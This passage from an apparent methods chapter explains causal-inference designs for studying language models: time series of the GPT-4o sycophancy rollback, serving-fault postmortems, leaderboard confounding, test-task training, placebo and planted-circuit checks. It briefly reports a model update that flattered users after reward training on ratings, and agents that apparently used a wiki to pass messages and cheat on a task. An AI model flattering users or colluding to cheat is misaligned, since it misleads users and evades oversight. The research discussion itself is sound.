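A researcher can study such an event with an interrupted time series, which measures an outcome repeatedly before and after a change and uses the earlier trend to estimate what would have happened without it. Suppose someone had sent the same prompts to the model every day and recorded the percentage of flattering answers:

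| | Days 1–4, old version | Days 5–7, update | Days 8–9, old version restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering answers (%) | 10, 11, 12, 13 | 30, 31, 32 | 17, 18 |
| Earlier trend, continued (%) | | 14, 15, 16 | 17, 18 |

The average rose by 19.5 points, from 11.5 to 31, but 3.5 of those points come from the trend. Fitting a trend and a jump together, as in regression discontinuity, separates the two and gives an estimated update effect of 16 points. This estimate assumes that the trend continued as before and that nothing else changed on day 5.

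Days 8 and 9 make the study a reversal design, in which the researcher makes a change, observes the outcome, undoes the change and observes again. Any cause of the rise other than the update would have had to start on day 5 and stop on day 8, which is much less likely than a coincidence on a single date.

Reversal designs work badly when a treatment has lasting effects, as psychotherapy is meant to. A developer can reverse a model update exactly by restoring the old weights, but this does not reverse the update's effects on users. They may trust the model less afterwards, and ChatGPT may have stored information from conversations they had while the update was live. The model's answers to fixed prompts, sent from an account with no history, are therefore a better outcome measure than users' ratings.

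Counts of complaints would be worse still, because news coverage can itself prompt complaints, and Willison (2025), a software blogger, had already heard from several journalists looking to cover the story. OpenAI also withdrew the update because the reaction was bad. When an unusually bad day triggers a reversal, part of the recovery may be a return to normal that would have happened anyway.

The actual reversal was more complicated than the example. Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with each conversation, to reduce the flattery. Comparing that Sunday afternoon with the following Wednesday would mix the effect of the new instructions with that of restoring the old weights. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reports that free users got the old version back before paying users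 did. During that gap, a researcher could have sent the same prompts from both kinds of account and compared the responses, which would have cancelled out any change common to both. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, so its description of the incident contains no daily series like the one in the table.

Even a perfect reversal would have tested only the update as a whole. In OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the first explanation was too much focus on short-term feedback. The later account describes several changes, including a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, better use of memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial individually, but OpenAI's early assessment was that they may have caused the problem in combination. Here is an invented example of how that could happen, again with percentages of flattering answers:

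| | Without the other changes | With the other changes |
|---|---|---|
| Without the new reward | 10 | 12 |
| With the new reward | 12 | 30 |

Withdrawing both parts lowers the figure from 30 to 10. The developer has to build and test all four versions to learn that removing either part alone would have eliminated 18 of those 20 points, and that each part adds only 2 points by itself. With five separate changes, there would be 32 versions.

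OpenAI had also tested the update before release by giving it to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. The outcomes included thumbs-up ratings, which resembled the feedback that the new reward had trained the model to get. The test could therefore have measured approval correctly and still missed the sycophancy. A larger test with the same outcomes would have measured approval more precisely but would not have solved this problem.

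### Faults in the serving software

A model's answers can get worse without any change to its weights, because they also depend on the software that sends each request to a server and chooses each token from the model's probabilities. In August 2025, users began to complain about the quality of Claude's answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traced the problem to faults in this software and denied that the company ever lowers quality to cope with demand.

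| Fault | Start | Models | Main fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to servers set up for much longer prompts | 5 August | Sonnet 4 | 4 September |
| Misconfigured servers sometimes produced very unlikely tokens, such as Thai characters in English text | 25 August | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | 2 September |
| A compiler error sometimes excluded the most probable token | 25–26 August | Haiku 3.5, possibly Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 | 4–12 September |

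Someone who saw only the answers might have concluded that Anthropic had retrained the models or replaced them with weaker ones. Comparing platforms could have tested this, because Amazon and Google also offer Claude through their cloud services. The faults that produced unlikely tokens and excluded probable ones did not affect those services. If the same prompts had given worse answers on Anthropic's service but not on Amazon's, new weights would have been an unlikely explanation, provided both services were supposed to run the same version.

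The routing fault would have been hard to detect at first, because it affected only 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. If it lowered accuracy on those requests by 20 percentage points, average accuracy would have fallen by 0.16 points. With accuracy near 50%, a tester would have needed about 1.5 million questions before the fault began and as many afterwards for an 80% chance of detecting the drop. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the fault affected 16% of requests. The average drop would then have been 3.2 points, and about 3,800 questions in each period would have been enough.

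These numbers hold only if each question has an independent chance of going to the wrong server. But follow-up requests tended to return to the same server, so a tester who asked every question in one conversation might have seen faults in every answer or in none. This also explains how some users could have serious problems while others noticed nothing.

Anthropic could in principle have used the routing fault as a natural experiment by comparing misrouted requests with correctly routed ones from the same hour. If the routing did not depend on what users had asked, the difference in the answers would be the effect of the wrong server. The postmortem gives the share of requests affected but not how much worse the answers were. Anthropic's privacy rules limited engineers' access to users' conversations, which made it harder to investigate the complaints.

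The timing of the complaints was also a poor guide to their cause. They rose sharply on 29 August, when a routine change in how Anthropic spread requests across servers sent many more of them to the wrong place. That change did harm only because the routing fault already existed. A workaround from December 2024 had also been hiding the compiler error, which began to affect answers when engineers removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the underlying problem. An interrupted time series can date the event that triggered a decline, but the fault may have been present for months.

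### Which accidents become public

Outsiders can study only the accidents they hear about, and Anthropic notes in the postmortem that it does not usually share so much technical detail. Google used an existing run to estimate the effect of penalising reasoning. If it chose that run because the effect was easy to see there, the effect in a typical run may be smaller.

Selective publication can exaggerate effects even when every figure is reported accurately. Suppose many faults each lower a model's score by 2 points, and the developer estimates each effect with a standard error of 3 points. If the developer investigates and publishes only the faults that seem to lower the score by more than 5 points, about one in six will become public, and their estimated effects will average 6.6 points. Faults that did no harm would rarely be published, although they matter just as much for estimating an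 average effect.

Published dates can also mislead. In *Model output quality* (2025), a public incident log, Anthropic announced on 12 September that it had found the causes of the output quality problems. A researcher who used that date as the event date would have compared two periods that both came after most of the harm was over.

Some incidents become public only because outsiders find them. *Import AI 472* (Clark, 2026) reports that researchers discovered AI agents, apparently from OpenAI, had been using a German wiki to exchange messages and help one another cheat on a task. OpenAI then acknowledged the incident and said it was working on a framework for when and how to share such cases. If developers were required to publish every accident of a given kind, whatever its effect, researchers could estimate the average effect instead of the effect in the most striking cases.

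## What can be inferred by comparing models that already exist?

Thousands of finished models are public, and leaderboards list their scores on standard tests, so a researcher can compare models that received some treatment with models that did not, without training any new ones. But nobody assigned the treatments at random, so the researcher has to identify the confounders, such as a company's computing power, and compare models that are alike on all of them.

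### Comparing like with like

Most models on public leaderboards are fine-tuned versions of a few base models, which companies have trained on large general collections of text. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether fine-tuning on mathematics problems raises scores on a maths test, and finds 200 models with these invented results:

| Base model | Models with maths fine-tuning | Their average score | Models without it | Their average score | Difference |
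|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 20 | 62 | 80 | 60 | +2 |
| Weak | 80 | 30 | 20 | 22 | +8 |
| Both together | 100 | 36.4 | 100 | 52.4 | −16 |

Across all 200 models, those with maths fine-tuning score 16 points lower than those without, but among models with the same base model, they score higher. This reversal, known as Simpson's paradox, occurs because people mostly chose the weak base model for maths fine-tuning.

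Adjustment makes the comparison within each group and then weights the groups by their share of all models. If X is the treatment, Y the outcome and Z the set of common causes, the formula is

P(Y | do(X = x)) = Σ_z P(Y | X = x, Z = z) P(Z = z).

The left side is the distribution of the outcome if every model received treatment x. Half of the models in the table have each base, so the average effect is the mean of 2 and 8, or 5 points. Matching pairs each treated model with an untreated one that has the same base, and the average difference between them is the average effect on the treated. It is 6.8 points here because 80 of the 100 treated models have the weak base, where the effect is 8 points.

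Both methods need treated and untreated models in every group. The researcher also has to avoid adjusting for anything the treatment changed. For instance, adjusting for the score on an easier arithmetic test taken after fine-tuning would remove part of the effect. Above all, the list of common causes has to be complete, and the researcher cannot confirm this from the data.

### Word counts and factual answers

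Researchers can also compare the possible answers to a question within one model. In *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions*, Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2022) asked why BERT and similar models complete "Barack Obama was born in" as they do. A model may have learned the fact, or it may just pick the place that its training data most often mention alongside Obama. Retraining on altered text would test this directly, but they tried to answer the question using existing models and their training data.

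The researchers first drew a causal graph, based on their own judgement, of how facts, sentences, training data and answers affect one another. They used it to choose which variables to hold fixed. For each subject, they took the name that most often shared a sentence with it, and matched this with the next most common name for the same prompt. They adjusted for the number of shared sentences, grouped into five ranges. They also included prompts that changed the meaning of the original fact, such as "Paris is not the capital of", to test whether models ignored everything but the subject.

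In 25 versions of BERT that differed in their random seeds, the name that appeared most often with the subject was 17.8 percentage points more likely to be the model's answer as a result. The effect ranged from almost zero for people's occupations to 57.7 points for the manufacturers of products. It was only 5.8 points in a RoBERTa model that the researchers trained themselves. In that model, appearing most often with the prompt's wording had a larger effect, 16.6 points.

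The word that appears most often with the subject had almost no effect in models with random weights, so the effect must come from training, but it may not come from sentences that contain both words. Elazar and colleagues assume that their graph includes every common cause, and they call hidden confounding the "Achilles heel" of most studies of this kind. Paris and France are closely connected in the world, so writers often name them together, but writers also link them without naming both, such as by describing Paris as the home of the French president. A model could learn the connection from all of this text, and the effect would be attributed to the shared sentences.

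The five ranges are also broad. In one of the paper's examples, Paris shares 31,535 sentences with France and 3,042 with Germany, but both numbers fall in the top range. Even a real effect would not prove that the model lacks the fact, because a model that knows Paris is the capital of France but overlooks the word "not" would also answer "France".

### Practice for the test

Newer models often score higher than older ones trained with the same amount of computation. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, investigated whether this is because they are more capable or because they have had more practice at the kind of task in the test. They compared 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion weights. They divided them at November 2023, because developers' reports from about that time begin to mention practices such as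 adding instructions and example answers to the pre-training data. To hold computation fixed, they fitted the equation

A = r + α max(0, log C − c) + θN + error.

Newer models were more accurate than older models pre-trained with the same amount of computation. The difference was 7.3 points on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on many subjects, and 19.1 points on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. These estimates account for the accuracy a model would get by guessing and the amount of computation at which accuracy starts to rise.

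Most developers keep their training data private, so the researchers could not measure how much each model had already trained on similar questions and adjust for it. Instead, they fine-tuned every model on the same additional data, either about 100,000 multiple-choice questions or 600,000 maths problems. The score difference between newer and older models then shrank to about half a point on both tests and was no longer statistically significant.

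They also showed that practice can create such a lead. Fine-tuned copies of the larger old models scored 8.6 points higher than the originals on MMLU and 22.3 points higher on GSM8K. Giving both groups further practice removed the lead again.

The method assumes that after enough practice, it no longer matters how much a model had before. A rival explanation is that newer models really were better at maths, and the 600,000 problems taught older models what they lacked. The researchers have good evidence against this kind of explanation for multiple-choice tests. On two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, newer and older models scored about equally when the test compared the probabilities of the possible answers. When the researchers listed the answers as options A to D, newer models led by 12.0 and 11.4 points. Making the reverse change to MMLU nearly eliminated the newer models' lead. Changing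 the format doesn't change what a model knows, so most of the lead on MMLU probably came from skill at multiple choice. This experiment did not include GSM8K, for which the rival explanation remains more plausible.

*Soft contamination* concerns another possibility, that training on reworded copies of some test questions also improves a model's answers to the rest. Such a gain would be harder to separate from real ability, because it would extend to questions the model had never seen.

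A real difference may also exist when the measured one is not statistically significant. In a separate analysis, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues estimated that factors other than practice gave the newer models an advantage of 0.0 points on GSM8K, with a standard error of 3.2. This estimate is compatible with an advantage of 6 points, about a third of the original lead. Practice removed nearly all of the lead on two of five harder tests, but less of it on the other three. For example, the lead fell from 3.6 points to 2.4 on MMLU-Pro, and from 1.6 to 1.3 on the hardest problems in the MATH benchmark. MMLU-Pro offers ten answers per question, whereas most of the practice questions had four. With four answers per MMLU-Pro question, practice reduced the lead from 4.9 points to 1.6, which was no longer significant.

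### An order among abilities

Leaderboards might also show how one ability affects another. Jin, Syrgkanis and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning*, used a leaderboard of 4,576 models with scores on six benchmarks. They treated the base model as a confounder, since a strong one improves every ability of the models made from it. Their method has three main steps:

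1. Assume that every benchmark score is a weighted sum of a few hidden abilities, with the same weights for each base model.
2. Among the fine-tuned versions of each base model, split the variation in scores into independent sources.
3. Look for an order of abilities in which each source directly changes one ability and affects others only through it. The order has to be the same for every base model, but the strength of the effects can differ.

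With three hidden abilities, the best order went from general problem-solving to following instructions, and from there to advanced maths. This implies that training a model to follow instructions should improve its maths, which the researchers tested by fine-tuning four base models on a benchmark of instructions. Accuracy changed as follows:

| Base model | Following instructions | Advanced maths |
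|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 33% to 50% | 23% to 28% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 36% to 55% | 29% to 32% |
| Llama-3-8B | 12% to 50% | 5% to 5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 16% to 63% | 13% to 12% |

The prediction held for the two Qwen models but not for Gemma or Llama-3-8B. Of these two, only Llama-3-8B was among the models used to find the order. Where maths scores rose, the models may not have become better at maths. Jin and colleagues suggest that following instructions helps a model understand the problem and give its answer in the required format.

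The inferred order depends on the assumption that, once the base model is fixed, the sources of variation are independent. This could fail, for example, if people who fine-tune models tend to use collections that contain both instructions and maths problems. Both scores would then rise together, even if neither ability affected the other.

The order also depends on which base models the researchers include. Jin and colleagues got the best fit after leaving out Qwen2-7B, and they limit their causal conclusions to the remaining four base models. According to the project page, adding two smaller base models changed the meaning of the first ability from general problem-solving to a trade-off between problem-solving and following instructions. The link from following instructions to maths was more stable.

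Holding the base model fixed removes one important confounder, the number of weights. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes an earlier analysis that extracted three abilities from the scores of many models. The ability that explained the most variation correlated at 0.70 with the logarithm of model size, so it may partly have measured size. Hardy (2026) warns that simple regressions on leaderboard scores confuse the effects of size and better training methods with features of the benchmarks and of the people who contribute models.

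### How strong would a hidden cause have to be?

Outsiders cannot measure some confounders. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2025) point out that most developers publish no figures on how much their training data overlap with the tests, and that nobody else can calculate the overlap without the data. But researchers can calculate how strong a hidden common cause would have to be to explain away a result. This is called sensitivity analysis, and a classic example is a 1959 paper on smoking by Jerome Cornfield and colleagues. Smokers had about nine times the lung cancer rate of non-smokers, so a hidden cause could explain the difference by itself only if it were at least nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers.

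For a difference in averages, a simple version of the calculation is

bias = γδ.

Here γ is how much the hidden cause changes the outcome, and δ is how much more common that cause is among treated units than among untreated units with the same known confounders. The formula assumes that γ is the same in both groups.

Elazar and colleagues left sensitivity analysis to future work, but their main result, an effect of 17.8 percentage points, can illustrate it. Suppose a close real-world connection to the subject makes a name 30 points more likely to be BERT's answer, regardless of how often the two appear in the same sentence. To explain the whole effect, such connections would have to be 59 points more common among the most frequent companions than among the names matched with them, for example 80% compared with 21%. This imbalance is large but not absurd, because the most frequent companion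 is often the name with the closest connection. A connection that raised the probability by only 10 points could not explain the whole effect, even if every most frequent companion had it and none of the matched names did.

The calculation turns a vague worry that something might be missing into a specific claim that people who know the subject can assess, but it cannot show whether such a cause exists.

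### Only released models

Developers do not release every model they train, and this selection can create associations that do not exist in the full set of trained models. Suppose a company trains 100 models, of which 25 are good at both maths and coding, 25 only at maths, 25 only at coding, and 25 at neither, so the two abilities are unrelated. If the company releases the 75 models that are good at something, half of the released models that are good at maths are good at coding, compared with all of those that are bad at maths. An outsider might conclude that learning maths harms coding. Adjusting for the base model would not correct this if all 100 models had the same one.

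Researchers then select again from the released models. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) extended an earlier leaderboard with the most-liked models on Hugging Face and hand-picked recent releases from well-known companies. This sample is reasonable for estimating the highest score attainable with a given amount of computation, as the paper does, because popular models are likely to be good. But it would be a poor basis for estimating how much a typical attempt at fine-tuning helps.

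The project page for the work on the order of abilities raises a similar concern. People fine-tune Qwen models especially often, probably because those models improve a lot. The average fine-tuning gain on a leaderboard may therefore be larger than the gain for a base model chosen at random.

Missing scores are another form of selection. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) combines two versions of a leaderboard that used different benchmarks. It assumes that, among models with the same abilities, whether a score is missing is unrelated to what the score would have been. This would fail if developers tried a benchmark privately and submitted only the models that happened to do well.

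### Instrumental variables

Economists sometimes get around hidden confounders by finding a third variable, called an instrument, that changes the treatment for reasons unrelated to the outcome. It has to meet three conditions:

- **Relevance:** the instrument affects the treatment.
- **Independence:** the instrument has no common cause with the outcome.
- **Exclusion:** the instrument affects the outcome only through the treatment.

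The effect of the treatment is then

(change in outcome due to the instrument) / (change in treatment due to the instrument).

Suppose a developer selects texts for training at random, but a quality filter discards some of them, and copies of some unselected texts enter the training data from other sources. The model ends up training on 80% of the selected texts and 20% of the others, and it scores 6 points higher on the selected ones. Dividing 6 by the 0.6 difference in training rates gives an estimated effect of 10 points for training on a text. Comparing trained-on texts with the rest would be misleading, because the filter discards poorly written texts more often, and well-written texts may be easier to predict. Random selection is independent of quality and has no obvious way to affect the score except through training. The estimate applies to texts whose inclusion depended on the selection,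 provided that selecting a text never caused its exclusion.

Good instruments are harder to find among finished models. The random seed satisfies independence, and it can affect which structures form inside a network. Suppose a researcher uses it as an instrument to estimate whether a certain attention head improves grammar. The seed also determines every other starting weight, and often the order of the data, so it can affect grammar in many ways that don't involve that head. More training runs would not help. If every run has its own seed, the seed perfectly predicts whether the head forms, so the instrumental estimate is identical to the ordinary association between the head and grammar across runs.

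The order of the training data fails for a similar reason. A researcher might use a text's random position in that order to estimate whether being able to recite the text helps a model answer questions about it. Models tend to remember recent texts slightly better, so position is only weakly relevant. Position may also violate exclusion, because a recent text may leave the model with fresher knowledge of the subject whether or not it can recite the wording.

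The weak link between position and recitation magnifies the error. Suppose a late position makes recitation 2 percentage points more likely and raises accuracy by 1 point, solely because the knowledge is fresher. The estimated effect of recitation would be 1/0.02, or 50 points, even if recitation had no effect on accuracy.

### Data mixtures as treatments

The mix of training data is especially hard to study using released models, because developers often adjust it after seeing test results. In *CAUSALMIX*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead created their own collection of models by fine-tuning a model with 500 million weights 512 times, on 100,000 examples each time. For each run, they randomly chose the shares of coding, instruction, maths, knowledge and safety data. They also varied the pool from which they drew the examples, to estimate how the best mixture depends on the quality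 and style of the available data.

They analysed the runs with double machine learning, a form of adjustment for cases with many variables or complicated relationships:

1. Predict each run's test score from the features of its data pool, using a model fitted to other runs, and subtract the prediction from the actual score.
2. Do the same for the logarithm of each kind of data's share.
3. Estimate how the remaining differences in shares relate to the remaining differences in scores, allowing the relationship to vary with the data pool.

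The researchers chose the mixtures at random, so there was no confounding for subtracting the predictions to remove, and the causal interpretation rests on that random choice. If they had chosen mixtures to suit the pool, the subtraction would have removed the resulting confounding. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that the causal interpretation would be weaker if someone had selected the mixtures using earlier results, as is usual with released models. The shares in each mixture also have to add up to 100%, so the effect of more maths data always depends on what it replaces.

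In a test with 400,000 training examples, one version of the method produced a mixture that gave the small model an average score of 33.4 on six benchmarks, compared with 30.5 for equal shares. On a second group of benchmarks, the mixture scored 24.3, compared with 24.7 for equal shares. The method can therefore improve scores on the targeted benchmarks, but the mixture it produces may not be better for other tasks.

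## How can the assumptions behind these designs be checked?

A result can look right on every measure and still not support a causal claim. Suppose that patching a direction in one layer changes 90% of a model's answers as intended. Getting 90% again on new prompts validates the result by confirming that the patch works reliably. Concluding that the model normally uses this direction also requires assuming that the patch does not work by activating a route that is normally dormant. Identification means showing that the conclusion follows from the data and stated assumptions such as this one. More prompts would not test the assumption, because the patch could activate the dormant route on all of them.

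Quasi-experiments can have the same problem. A difference-in-differences estimate may be precise and similar across model sizes even if the trends are not parallel.

### What papers disclose

In May 2026, Lin and Liu published an audit of ten interpretability papers that use causal language. None had a section on identification assumptions, although six discussed some assumptions elsewhere. Five used a validation measure, such as how well a circuit reproduces a model's behaviour, to support a causal claim without separating validation from identification, and three more partly did so. The other two, including one by Makelov and colleagues, critiqued such measures. None of the 30 papers in a second sample had a section on assumptions, and between 19 and 26 relied on validation measures in this way, depending on how the auditors resolved disagreements between two coders.

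These counts are weak evidence about the field as a whole. Lin and Liu picked the first ten papers by hand, and one person coded them. Even in a random sample, finding none in ten would be compatible with up to 26% of all papers having such a section. For the second sample, the coders read only titles, abstracts and basic details such as the venue. An abstract cannot contain a section on assumptions, so a count of zero was almost guaranteed. The coders agreed on how far a paper disclosed its assumptions for 57% of papers, compared with about 42% expected by chance (a kappa of 0.26, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). This low agreement may mean that abstracts contain too little information to judge, though Lin and Liu take it as a sign that papers state their assumptions unclearly.

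Their proposal does not depend on the counts. They want authors to follow five rules:

1. Say in the abstract whether the claim is causal or only about an association.
2. Name the identification strategy.
3. List the assumptions in a numbered section, with the reasons and evidence for each.
4. For each core assumption, test it, calculate how the results would change if it were false, or say what finding would count against it.
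5. Explain how the conclusions would change if key assumptions failed.

Lesci and colleagues' study of memorisation already does much of this, since it defines its estimand and states both of its assumptions. Under the fourth rule, it could also report how large a violation of those assumptions would remove the effect. In the earlier invented example, the model improved by 120 on the training batch and by 90 on held-out text. The effect would disappear if, even without training on the batch, the model would have improved a third more on it than on held-out text. Readers can judge whether that is plausible more easily than whether trends are "parallel". Lin and Liu acknowledge that such sections could become boilerplate, and want reviewers to distinguish real tests from routine checklists.

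Joshi and colleagues want researchers to state the estimand, the kinds of intervention that the claim covers, and the set of explanations that their evidence cannot tell apart. The size of that set depends on which tests the researchers can run. For example, a magnetised iron filing can look and weigh the same as an unmagnetised one, and only a magnet reveals the difference. Similarly, if sentiment and topic always change together in a dataset, no analysis of that dataset can establish which of the two a feature represents.

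### Placebo tests on random networks

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Using a standard analysis, they found spots in its brain that seemed to predict the emotions involved. The analysis tested many spots without correcting for their number. With 10,000 spots and a 0.1% risk of a false positive at each, about ten would seem predictive by chance.

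The salmon served as a placebo test because a dead fish has no emotions to detect. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, propose using networks with random weights in the same way. The researcher applies a method to the trained network and to B random versions of it, then counts the number k of random versions that score at least as high as the trained one. The p-value is

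(1 + k)/(B + 1).

They tried this on probes, simple classifiers that predict a property of a text from a network's activations. Using activations from each layer of BERT and of 20 random versions of BERT, the probes predicted whether film reviews were positive or negative. The probes on the trained network did better than guessing in every layer, but the test could not distinguish them from the probes on the random networks in any layer. For parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, the test could distinguish them only in the middle layers.

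BERT may still have learned something about sentiment, because its advantage over the random networks grew in later layers and the test was weak. With 20 random networks, the lowest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048, and the p-value rises to 0.095 if one random network does as well as BERT. Testing 12 layers also requires the correction for multiple comparisons that was missing from the salmon analysis. With that correction, a layer could reach significance at the 0.05 level only if the test used at least 239 random networks.

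The choice of placebo also determines what the comparison shows. A random network's activations still carry information about which words a review contains, so a probe can learn that "awful" signals a negative review. A probe that beats chance therefore shows only that the activations contain information about sentiment. It must also beat probes on random networks to show that training made this information easier to extract. In another experiment, Méloux and colleagues predicted the locations of places from a Pythia model's activations. This time they randomised the layers but kept the trained embeddings, the lists of numbers that first represent each token. The embeddings already contained some geographical information, and this placebo kept them from attributing it to the later layers. Probes on the trained model's final layers still predicted locations better than probes on the randomised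 ones.

Sparse autoencoders raise similar doubts. Researchers often judge a feature by having a language model describe it, then testing whether a model can use the description to recognise where the feature is active. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) compared these scores for trained and random versions of the Pythia models. The two versions scored similarly at 6.9 billion weights, but the trained version did better at 70 million. The score fell almost to chance when the embeddings were replaced with fresh random noise each time a token appeared, so it does measure something. But many features in the random networks responded to just one or a few tokens, which makes them easy to describe, while features in later layers of the trained networks responded to a wider range. A high score therefore shows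 that a feature has a describable pattern, but it doesn't show that training produced the feature.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised part of the autoencoder instead of the network. Their partly random versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. On a test of precise edits to the model's behaviour, the partly random versions scored 0.73 and the fully trained ones 0.72. However, in one version that matched the trained autoencoders on interpretability, each direction could turn by up to 37 degrees from its random start, enough to reach a similarity of 0.6 with a direction originally at right angles to it. Some of that version's success may therefore come from learning.

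A placebo test can only expose errors that would also occur in the placebo, so passing one does not prove an assumption. In the earlier example of confounding inside a model, a layer's activations predict refusal only because something earlier in the network drives both. The activations would predict refusal in the trained model but not in a random one, so using a random model as the placebo would not expose the confounding. Kuditipudi and colleagues' control, a model trained on the same texts in another order, was well chosen because it would also have shown a trend if later texts had been easier to predict.

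### Networks with a planted mechanism

Researchers can also test a method on a network whose mechanism they chose. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents software that translates short algorithms directly into transformer weights. For example, a block of neurons can mark each "x" in a text and an attention head can average the marks to calculate what fraction of the tokens are "x". Researchers can be certain of the mechanism because the weights did not come from training. But these networks are unlike trained ones, since most of their weights are zero and each variable is stored separately.

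Lindner and colleagues trained a compression step that fits the variables into less space, to make the networks more realistic. One compressed network, which sorts numbers, still gave almost entirely correct answers. But the outputs of its layers had an average similarity of only about 0.8 to those of the original, where 1 means the same direction. It had begun to store each token's target position as a single number instead of using a separate entry for each possible position. The planted answer was therefore no longer exactly right, which could not be detected from the network's accuracy alone.

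Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, instead trained 86 small networks to follow known circuits. During training, they swapped activations between inputs and penalised a network whenever its output differed from the one the circuit predicted. They also swapped activations outside the circuit and penalised any change in the output, because otherwise those parts of the network came to perform some of the circuit's computation.

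In later tests, replacing activations with their averages affected the output only for parts inside the circuit, but setting them to zero also affected it for parts outside. Those outside parts probably contribute a constant, which swapping activations between inputs cannot detect. The known circuits in InterpBench therefore include the parts that carry information that varies between inputs, but not everything the network needs.

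The way researchers plant a mechanism can also favour some methods over others. On InterpBench, a method that tests connections by intervening on them beat several methods that estimate their importance from gradients, which measure how the output responds to tiny changes. Gupta and colleagues found that these networks had very small gradients, possibly because of the training procedure, so the ranking may differ in ordinary networks.

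The benchmark that Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, created to compare interpretability methods uses five models, but only one has a known circuit. It is a small network in the style of InterpBench, trained on sentences like the one about Mary and John. For GPT-2 small and three larger models, the benchmark instead measures how closely the circuits that a method finds reproduce the full model's behaviour. This is validation, and the two kinds of score can disagree:

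| How the method finds circuits | Score on the known circuit (higher is better) | Gap from GPT-2's behaviour (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Patches every connection | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| Estimates the effect of patching in values from another prompt | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| Estimates the effect of patching in average values | 0.78 | 0.29 |
| Compares activations without intervening | 0.71 | 0.42 |
| Ranks connections at random | 0.44 | 0.75 |

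The score on the known circuit is the probability that a method ranks a connection inside the circuit above one outside it. Patching every connection gave the best result on GPT-2 but did worse than random on the known circuit. Mueller and colleagues used fewer examples for this slow method, which may partly explain the low score. Testing on one small network is also noisy, since even random rankings averaged 0.44 instead of the expected 0.5.

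A benchmark can favour methods that share its assumptions. When methods that estimate the effect of patching are tested on GPT-2, the benchmark scores a circuit by replacing everything outside it with values from another prompt. This favours circuits found using the same kind of replacement. On the known circuit, values from another prompt had no advantage over averages.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which covers a competition based on this benchmark, reports large gains in locating variables from new methods that use non-linear functions. The gains are hard to interpret because the competition tests whether interventions change the model's behaviour as expected, and a flexible function can pass this test even when the proposed algorithm is wrong. The benchmark's private test set includes new names, which guards against memorised names but not against this problem.

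Korznikov and colleagues planted features instead of circuits. They built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions, with about 20 active at a time, and trained four types of autoencoder to recover the directions. Three types recovered only 7% to 9% of them, although they explained about 71% of the variation in the activations. The recovered directions were almost all among the most common, and the most common 8% account for about 55% of the times any direction was active. The low recovery rate therefore makes these autoencoders look worse than they were.

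The fourth type recovered 43% of the directions, but 99.9% when every direction was equally common. A method that succeeds on a planted mechanism can therefore fail when the mechanism is made more realistic, and it may also fail on a trained language model, in which many mechanisms share the same components. Lindner and colleagues call tests on their networks a "minimum bar". Failing such a test is a stronger reason to doubt a method than passing is to trust it, though a method can also fail because the test network is unusual, as the small gradients in InterpBench show.

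### Calibration against an experiment

If a randomised experiment has already answered a question, researchers can check whether a quasi-experiment gives the same answer. *Evaluating the Econometric Evaluations of Training Programs with Experimental Data* (LaLonde, 1986) did this for a US job-training programme that had assigned applicants at random. The experimental estimate of the programme's effect on men's earnings was an increase of about $886 a year. LaLonde replaced the randomised control group with men from national surveys and applied the usual statistical methods. The resulting estimates varied widely, and many were large and negative.

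Imbens and Xu (2024) report in *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods* that men in the experiment earned about $3,000 on average in 1975, before the training, compared with $14,000 and $19,000 in the two main surveys. In 1999, Rajeev Dehejia and Sadek Wahba came close to the experimental result by using only survey participants who resembled the trainees. But they studied a subset of the men in the experiment, for whom the experimental effect was $1,794, so even within one programme, the experimental result to match depended on which participants the researchers included.

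A developer could run a similar test for memorisation:

1. Insert a randomly chosen half of a set of passages into one training run, as in Hubble, and save checkpoints.
2. At a later checkpoint, compare the model's predictions of the inserted passages with its predictions of those left out. The difference is the experimental answer.
3. Set aside the omitted passages and estimate the same effect by difference-in-differences, with ordinary held-out text as the control group.
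4. Repeat the third step with less suitable control texts, such as text from another source, and record how far the estimates move from the experimental answer.

The last step would show how much unequal trends bias the estimate in practice. Both analyses have to cover the same passages, number of copies and checkpoint, or they will measure different effects. The experiment also has to be precise. If it gives an effect of 30 and difference-in-differences gives 24, each with an independent standard error of 6, the 95% interval for the difference runs from −23 to 11, so a large bias could remain undetected.

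For tokenisers, a developer could take a few thousand strings around the vocabulary cut-off and decide by lottery which to include. After training, the average difference in log-probability between included and excluded strings would be an experimental estimate of the effect of inclusion. The developer could compare it with the regression discontinuity estimate from a similar model with an ordinary vocabulary. The lottery could not cover strings that form part of longer entries, since byte-pair encoding needs them to build those entries. A second lottery among much more common strings could test whether the effect also holds far from the cut-off, which trying different windows around the cut-off cannot establish.

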